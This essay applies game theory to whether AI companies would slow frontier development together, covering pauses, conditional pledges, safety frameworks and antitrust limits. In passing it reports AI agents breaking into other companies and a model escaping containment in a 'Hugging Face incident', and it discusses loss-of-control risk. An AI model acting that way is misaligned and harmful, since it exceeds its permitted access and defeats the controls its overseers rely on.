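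The basic prisoner's dilemma doesn't predict either pause, because racing is always the better choice in that game. A stag hunt predicts a pause only if the company expects its rivals to pause too, and OpenAI had little reason to expect that. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that only days before the August announcement, Anthropic had said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safeguards.

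A better explanation is plain self-interest, meaning reasons that would apply whatever rivals did, such as avoiding lawsuits, keeping staff and preventing another embarrassing accident. OpenAI's agents had already broken into at least two other companies. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of the company's researchers would have left without a pause.

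Fear for everyone's safety could also lead one company to slow down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader facing a high enough hazard slows for a while even if its rival never will, because the leader's own models create the danger. OpenAI may have seen itself as that leader when it paused, since Astra was a major advance. But its conditions for resuming in September were that it had fixed the gap and tested the system again, and neither depended on where its rivals stood.

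The pauses also gave rivals a brief chance to show what they would do when another company held back. In August, Anthropic's position was that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would have carried on too, but so would a company in a stag hunt if it doubted that Google, Meta and xAI would join the pause or expected OpenAI to be back at full speed within weeks. A two-week pause by one company was too limited to test what Anthropic would do in a general slowdown.

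Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said that the decision to stop training and evaluating OpenAI's most capable models had hurt the company competitively. Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But OpenAI was still seeking money for the race, reportedly at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

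### Anthropic's steps and the flow of new models

Anthropic's main unilateral step was to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which did not slow anything down by itself. A company that hopes it is in a stag hunt might do this to reassure its rivals, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma might also do it, as long as the evaluators didn't slow it down. The step could also be good for business.

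Amodei himself describes such a benefit. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If researchers prefer careful employers, a company that abandons caution gains less from racing, which lowers T. Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters.

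Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes accepts short-term losses to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that outside pressure may have left it little choice in some cases. If Anthropic had little choice in those cases, they aren't evidence of what it prefers.

Meanwhile, OpenAI kept releasing new products. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards. It released the model two days later, 16 days after announcing the August pause. On September 28, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The next day, with its own training still paused, it launched a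 range of products meant to make AI more independent.

The other companies also kept releasing models quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on November 18.

New releases are a poor measure of what companies decided after September, because the companies had begun work on many of these models earlier. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, which is better evidence that the chief executive's call for a slowdown hadn't yet slowed the company. But his plan never promised that Anthropic would slow down alone.

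| Action | Prisoner's dilemma predicts | Stag hunt predicts | Plain self-interest predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses for about two weeks | no pause | a pause only if rivals are likely to join | a pause if another accident would cost more than the delay |
| Anthropic admits evaluators | yes, if they don't slow it down | yes, to reassure rivals | yes, if it attracts staff and customers |
| All keep releasing models | yes | yes, if they distrust each other | yes, if the models are profitable |

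In September, the venture capitalist David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, proposed a simpler test by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to turn regulation to their own advantage. But their refusal wouldn't prove him right, because a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to go first, whether the game is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

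How companies respond to rules that would bind them all may reveal more. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. In either game, a company should welcome a rule that makes everyone safer without burdening it too much. OpenAI may have opposed these proposals because it disliked their details or didn't want different rules in each state. But its lobbying is a reason to doubt that it would accept every binding limit, which makes a deadlock harder to rule out.

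### Did companies keep earlier promises?

The leading companies had already made joint safety promises in July 2023, when seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Nine more companies joined later. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting publicly on what the models could do.

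In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. The average score was a little over half. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

Strong security against theft is expensive, so the low score may mean that companies neglected their promise to provide it. But a company that protected its weights well without disclosing it would also score zero. The study is therefore better evidence of what rivals and the public could verify than of what companies did. That difference may not matter much to a rival deciding whether to trust a promise.

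At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework defining which risks would be too severe to accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Publishing a framework was the easier commitment, and the companies met even that one incompletely. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) found twelve frameworks and scored them between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries.

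Companies and critics also disagreed about whether some releases broke the promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety documentation until weeks later. Time reported that 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google said it was fulfilling them. Without an agreed standard for what counts as a breach, rivals can't reliably punish one, and a company can believe it has kept its word when others think it hasn't.

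OpenAI's behaviour in August 2026 is a rare case in which a costly safety promise seems to have had some effect. Its framework required stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level, and the company delayed Astra while it worked on them. Altman explained the decision by saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety. But the company had just suffered a serious accident and might have slowed down anyway. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, so it was keeping a promise that it could change.

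In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team doing this research never received anything near that amount. Keeping the pledge would have left fewer chips for OpenAI's other work, much as keeping a promise to slow down would. The episode shows how OpenAI weighed that tradeoff, but the pledge was not part of a deal with rivals, so it does not show how OpenAI would act if rivals were keeping their side of a deal.

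### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, asks for much less. Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg signed for their companies, and Brockman for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of protection that each company training and deploying frontier models should have:

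- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them as well
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

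*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices in the Accord. A company could therefore sign without giving up much, whether it was in a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, so rivals can learn almost nothing about its payoffs from its signature. Zuckerberg, for example, signed after objecting in July to talk of restricting superintelligence, and nothing in the Accord required him to change his mind.

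Public evidence of compliance comes mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both brought in outside evaluators that autumn. This fits the third layer, but Amodei had promised evaluators for Anthropic more than two weeks before the signing. The Accord may have had more influence on companies that hadn't already planned such steps, but less is known about them. Existing controls also don't always work. OpenAI already had a system for keeping its models off the internet when one got past it in the Hugging Face incident.

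The regular meetings could be the most useful part. OpenAI has said that it will work with other frontier labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and that it wants international agreement on when development should slow or stop. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement because he thought it would help establish common knowledge that companies may need ways to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In a stag hunt, common knowledge can matter as much as a promise, because each company needs to know that the others want to hold back and expect it to do the same. So far, the companies have common knowledge that they might need to slow down, but not that any of them will.

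### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that leading companies want a slowdown to preserve their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern about safety is probably genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei published his essay and was still preparing to sell shares to the public. In Karpf's view, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and the company will revise them if they get in its way.

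Forkast makes a related objection to both companies' plans. Established labs can afford the compulsory testing that Amodei wants, but smaller ones may not. The industry-led standards that Altman prefers would leave control with the companies that build the technology.

An incumbent could want a slowdown even if it thought AI was perfectly safe. Suppose a leader has a 60% chance of winning whether both companies race or both slow down, but saves money if both slow down. It then prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. But if racing alone would raise its chance to 80%, it would break an unenforced promise to slow down whenever the extra chance was worth more than the savings. A leader with this motive might therefore ask for a binding rule.

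The evidence only partly fits this suspicion. If leaders want to freeze the race, companies that are behind should object. Zuckerberg did object in July, when Meta's models trailed the leaders'. But Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, although xAI was not among the top three developers either. OpenAI also resisted compulsory audits, which one of the largest companies should have welcomed if such rules mainly hurt small rivals.

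Karpf's other objection is that companies shouldn't set the pace, because an industry that writes its own rules will protect itself. This would apply even if every leader were sincere. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already do more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

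Amodei's proposals in November address part of this criticism. He asked for legislation, said that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and opposed any weakening of companies' existing liability for harm. These positions could cost Anthropic money, so they are harder to explain as an attempt to protect an incumbent. But companies that agreed among themselves to slow down would still choose a pace that suited their own payoffs. Their agreement could be stable, because they all wanted to keep it, and still let AI advance faster than the public would choose, since the public has more to lose and less to gain.

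## What does a pledge to slow down only if rivals do achieve?

A company that fears being the only one to slow down can make its promise depend on what its rivals do. It can promise to hold back if they do (a matching pledge), or keep the right to relax its safeguards if they don't match them (an escape clause). Either can protect it from being left behind. In a stag hunt, a company that makes a matching pledge wants to keep it, but two companies can each make one and go on racing without breaking their word, because neither has held back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would rather break its matching pledge as soon as its rival holds back.

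### A promise to match

Suppose A can see what B does and respond immediately. The table gives A's payoffs for three plans in the same stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma as before.

| A's plan | Stag hunt, B holds back | Stag hunt, B races | Prisoner's dilemma, B holds back | Prisoner's dilemma, B races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold back whatever B does | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| hold back only if B does | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
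| race whatever B does | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, matching B is never worse for A than always racing or always holding back. If A had to choose without seeing B's move, it would need to be more than 50% confident that B would hold back before doing so itself. If A can match, any chance that B will hold back makes matching better than racing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing once B has held back, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If B foresees this, it won't hold back.

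The pledge would work in a prisoner's dilemma if something forced A to keep it, such as a law or B's threat to race in later rounds if A cheated. A would then copy whatever B did, so B would get 3 for holding back and 2 for racing. B would hold back, and both companies would get 3 instead of 2, although only A had bound itself.

It could also come from hardware. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a report from a working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. The group assumes that world leaders would rather pause if they were confident that others were pausing too, or that they would detect cheating reasonably soon. It thinks such leaders could keep up a pause for at least ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models, while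 most or all of the older chips went out of use. A government that later wanted to cheat would have little hardware to do it with, so the others would not need to trust its intentions as much. The leaders would still have to agree to start the pause.

### Why two matching pledges may not be enough

If A and B both promise to hold back if the other does, they can keep their promises by both holding back or by both racing, since neither meets the other's condition while racing. If each waits for the other to slow down first, the race continues.

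A pledge that demands too much certainty makes it more likely that both companies race. Suppose each company in the stag hunt is 70% confident that the other will hold back, but has pledged to hold back only if it is at least 90% confident. Both will race, although each would do better on average by holding back.

The outcome also depends on what the companies do first. If each company copies its rival, two that start out racing never slow down, and two that start out holding back never race.

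If both companies agree to stop on the same day, neither has to go first, and each has to trust the other only until it can see whether the other has stopped. They would need to name an action that outsiders can check, such as ending a particular training run, because "slowing down" could mean many different things.

Rivals might also use a shared measure of progress. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, OpenAI published its models' perplexity over time partly to help establish such a measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI suggests using it with other tests to judge when a model has reached an agreed limit. Someone would still need to check the scores, since a company could report those of a weaker model than its best.

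With more than two companies, an assurance contract can serve the same purpose. Each company signs a promise that takes effect only when enough others have signed. Crowdfunding often works this way, with backers paying only if the project reaches its target. If six developers sign a contract that requires all six signatures, it binds none of them until all have signed. Signing is therefore safe in a stag hunt, and once all six have signed, each has a reason to slow down if it expects the others to.

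A signature may not raise that expectation much. Aumann's objection applies here too, because a company that meant to race would also sign if it gained from its rivals slowing down. In a prisoner's dilemma, all six might sign and then all race. An assurance contract ensures only that no company promises alone, so a company that kept its promise could still find that every rival had broken theirs.

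The companies would also have to decide how many signatures were enough. Requiring all six would give each a veto, while requiring only three could leave an equally advanced company racing outside the agreement. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change dealt with a similar problem by requiring ratification by 55 countries, including industrialized countries that together accounted for at least 55% of the industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. A contract among AI developers could require the signature of every company within, say, six months of the frontier, and let the rest join later.

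### Promises to relax if rivals are careless

Under an escape clause, a company adopts strong safeguards but says it may weaken them if a rival does without. This limits what it can lose by being careful. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring carries a computing overhead of about 20%. A company might accept that overhead for a few months while its rivals caught up on safety, but not for years while they used the same computing power to build better models. Without an escape clause, it might never promise the monitoring.

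The clause can also deter rivals, much as a grim trigger does. In the prisoner's dilemma, B gains from dropping its safeguards only until A drops its own. In the stag hunt, the threat is unnecessary, because B already does better by keeping its safeguards if A does.

This is risky, however, when companies can't see each other's safeguards well. Suppose two companies begin with equally strong safeguards and take turns adjusting them. Each underestimates the other's by 10%, because it can't see all of them, and then sets its own 2% above that estimate. Each company believes throughout that it is the more careful of the two, but each adjustment leaves its safeguards at about 92% of the other's level. After five adjustments, safeguards have fallen to 65% of the original level, and after ten, to 43%.

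The underestimate is plausible, since the study of the White House commitments found that companies disclosed little about how they protected their model weights.

People who defend escape clauses often argue that one company's safeguards achieve little when another company has none. This argument is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If a terrorist can get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, a second company may not prevent an attack by making its equally capable model refuse. But a model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous whether or not other models have escaped. An escape clause limited to misuse would therefore be easier to justify than one that also covered loss of control.

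### What the companies have written

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When OpenAI announced this version in April 2025, it said it might adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards."

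It said that before making an adjustment, it would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

These conditions make the clause much narrower than a general right to copy careless rivals. The public acknowledgement is especially useful because rivals would know that OpenAI had relaxed its rules. The condition about overall risk would be hard to meet if each careless company adds danger of its own.

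But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. Under its framework, a group of company leaders makes recommendations, senior leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. So the people who decide whether a rival has been careless work for a company that might profit from their decision. The clause also applies only once a rival has released a system, so it would do little for a company worried about what a rival was developing in secret.

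The framework's table of thresholds contains a promise about the most dangerous capabilities that doesn't mention rivals. If a model reaches the Critical level in hacking, biology or self-improvement, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, so a rival has to consider whether OpenAI will still have this rule when a model reaches that level, and whether it will follow it.

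Laws are harder for a company to change than its own pledges. OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. Those requirements still apply when a rival is careless, unless the law makes an exception.

Anthropic has moved further towards conditional promises. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect in March describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But a footnote in that version said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

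On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, which has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July 8, explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem." Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

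The new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. A second list contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. For example, it recommends that once AI can automate AI research, every frontier developer make a strong argument that its models don't have dangerous goals and that even a government's hackers are unlikely to steal them. Under its matching pledge, Anthropic aims to follow these recommendations when it "can be confident" that other relevant developers are doing the same.

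Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted in PC Gamer. A company could say this in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a company that thought its rivals would never slow down could pledge to match them with little risk. The pledge would help show which game Anthropic is in only if rivals did slow down and Anthropic then had to choose whether to follow.

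It may be hard to tell when that has happened. Anthropic itself warns that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to judge every developer's safety arguments, with national regulators coordinating their standards. It suggests that independent auditors or standards bodies could do this voluntarily until then. An outside judge would help most with a matching pledge, because a company that wanted to keep racing could always find some fault in its rivals' safeguards.

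In the policy, Anthropic proposes that companies under a credible safety regime would need to defend their models against theft by outsiders, but not by each other. Cooperation could therefore make safety less expensive. That would raise the payoff from mutual restraint (R), and such a change can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* took a similar position in its February 2025 version. It recommended some measures for the whole industry and said that Google's adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. If every company makes its safeguards depend on the others', they can all adopt the safeguards or all skip them without breaking a promise.

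### Should one company stop first?

In autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander started a dispute about whether a worried company should stop before its rivals do. His post *Against SURA* attacks a strategy he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness." According to his definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), supporters think that companies worried about AI must stop whether or not the race goes on without them, that worried employees should quit, and that worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on their own. He says supporters have no plan for what to do if others keep racing.

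Alexander does want companies and governments to stop together. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length a later reply in which he ranks a mutual pause first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. In an earlier dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, he made fun of people who respond to a proposal for a joint pause by the United States and China by objecting that China would race ahead. The dialogue's pause supporter grants that China might refuse or cheat, and would rather discuss that.

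Alexander opposes giving up the race when no agreement is in sight. According to Mowshowitz, he thinks a global pause is the best plan but will probably not happen. Much of the hope for a good outcome therefore depends on careful companies being at the frontier, a position they would give up by stopping.

An invented example shows what this argument depends on. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% with a global pause. Without one, it is 20% if a careful company stays in the race and 40% if the company leaves. If the company stays, there is a 10% chance of a global pause, which makes the overall chance of catastrophe 18.5%. Leaving for good makes the world safer only if it raises the chance of a pause from 10% to more than 61%. If leaving also slowed the race enough to reduce the 40% to 30%, the chance of a pause would still have to rise above 46%. Either increase is a lot to expect from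 one company's departure.

Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company can stop without leaving for good. In his plan, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped all frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capabilities research too. It moves the staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

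If a failed pause puts the company far enough behind its rivals to raise the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 22%, the pause is worth trying when it raises the chance of a global pause from 10% to more than about 21%.

A company that cares only about its own payoffs can make a similar calculation. Suppose it holds back for m months while its rivals race, which costs it P − S a month. If they then join, both sides gain R − P a month for n months. Going first is worthwhile if the chance that the pause brings them in is above:

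**m(P − S) / (n(R − P))**

If a one-month pause could lead to a year of mutual restraint, a company needs to be about 8% confident that its rival will reciprocate in the basic stag hunt, and 29% in Aumann's. It needed 50% and 87.5% confidence, respectively, when neither company could see the other's choice or reverse its own. But the formula assumes that a failed pause does no lasting damage. If a failed pause lowers the company's payoff by 0.25 a month for the following year, the confidence needed in the basic stag hunt rises from 8% to 27%.

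In a prisoner's dilemma, the formula can give an equally low figure, but the rival is less likely to join because it would rather race while the first company holds back. It has a reason to join only if it believes that the first company would respond to refusal or later cheating by racing again. Irving's condition for resuming therefore matters here, because a company that stopped for good could not make that threat.

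Irving also disputes that a company would find it easier to promise a pause if others join than to pause first. To keep that promise, the company would have to use ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, and why, to decide whether they had done enough. He doubts that companies act on such evidence. A company that pauses first can define the pause to suit its own teams, then work with others on a shared definition.

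Irving's plan doesn't avoid this problem entirely, since the company must still decide whether others have followed before it resumes. But it stays paused while the evidence is unclear, whereas a company with a matching pledge keeps racing. The paused company's investors would presumably press it to conclude quickly that nobody had followed. It could reduce that pressure by announcing beforehand how long it would wait and what would count as a response.

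Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well fail and that people should prepare for that, but he thinks Alexander exaggerates the conflict between the two aims. He thinks extreme forms of SURA could make things worse if the race continued, but reasonable ones would probably help even then, though he is unsure. He also thinks the two sides differ less in practice than it first appears.

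Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives an economic reason to side with Alexander. Careful companies have to pay for monitoring and for delays when something looks dangerous, which they can afford only with a lead and some market power. If they paused, the companies behind would catch up, and closer competition would push everyone to take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so waiting looks safer to him than to Irving or Mowshowitz. Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

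Decker's argument is strongest against a pause that is long relative to the company's lead. A company six months ahead would keep most of its lead if it paused for a month, but one only a few weeks ahead could lose its lead.

### Would the careful companies stop later?

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, attacks Alexander's fallback plan. As Buterin describes it, safety-minded companies would race to widen their lead, then pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. They would use the time gained to make one AI safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

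Buterin objects that this is the opposite of a rule Alexander used to defend, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A company that thinks it is the good one may race to stay ahead of the bad ones, but its rivals can think the same about themselves, and then everyone races. He sees little practical difference between this careful plan and a cruder one in which America simply tries to win.

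The plan also leaves the hardest promise until last. The companies would have to stop just when a lead was worth most and they had the fewest rounds left to punish cheating. Alexander accepts that they might fail to agree. A matching pledge made now, with an agreed measure and a way of checking it, would let them practice on a smaller pause first.

In his reply to Buterin, Alexander compares stopping alone to giving up nuclear weapons while one's enemies keep theirs. He would like everyone to disarm, but wouldn't ask one country to do it first. Pace responds by imagining a world where firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would ruin every harvest and cause human extinction. One country is secretly building enough weapons to threaten this and seize power, so another races to do the same first. Pace asks whether anyone should reward the second country for its better intentions.

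Much of the disagreement is about payoffs. In Alexander's comparison, a country that keeps its weapons is safer than one without them as long as nobody fires. Each country would therefore like to be the only one armed, which is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. In Pace's story, trying to get ahead itself threatens everyone, which is closer to a stag hunt or a harmony game. Neither comparison can establish how dangerous AI is, so people who disagree about that are unlikely to persuade each other with these comparisons.

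Lifland favors a version of Irving's plan applied to countries. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have the United States resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Even then, he would want it to go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down too.

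Anthropic's own first steps are far smaller. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei's promise that for 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving future ones. The company describes this waiting period as an experiment. Häggström finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but he now thinks slowing to 85 would be a more accurate comparison.

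Lifland is slightly more positive. His median estimate is that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. By comparison, he estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He also values the 14-day wait as practice.

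Anthropic would lose little by taking a step this small if nobody followed, but for the same reason rivals would learn little from it about what Anthropic would give up. The step could achieve more as the start of a series. Anthropic could promise to extend the wait to 30 days if OpenAI and Google adopted 14, and then to 60 if they adopted 30. No company would have to wait more than about a month longer than the others, and each would learn something from every step before taking the next.

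### The limits that antitrust law sets

Rivals have to talk to each other to agree on a start date or a shared limit, and competition law restricts what they can agree to. US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise to release better products more slowly could look like such an agreement, whatever the reason for it. Farrell and Rabin's example of a suspicious proposal is a matching pledge: "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine."

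This gives companies a reason to prefer pausing alone, which is the hardest step to justify commercially but involves no agreement with anyone. A public offer to pause if others do is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has sometimes treated an invitation to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted it. An assurance contract is also riskier than pausing alone, because it is openly an agreement between competitors.

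In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Similar statements by rivals don't by themselves prove an agreement, since companies can reach the same view separately. But the more clearly a company states what it will do and what it wants from rivals in return, the more useful its statement is to them and the more it resembles an offer.

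Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work needn't wait for one. They could both be right, because companies can share much safety research without agreeing on how fast to develop new models, which is the kind of agreement that most needs legal cover.

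If a waiver let companies discuss when to release their models, they could also use the meetings to protect their profits or keep smaller rivals out. A narrow waiver might cover only limits on training and on the use of AI in AI research, exclude prices and customers, and require an official to attend. Regulators could instead issue guidance on which talks are lawful. This would go less far, but it might be enough for companies to agree on how to measure progress and whom to trust as a judge.

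A binding speed limit like the one Amodei proposed in November would avoid much of this trouble. Companies slowing down under a law don't have to agree with each other first, and none of them has to decide whether the others have met its conditions.
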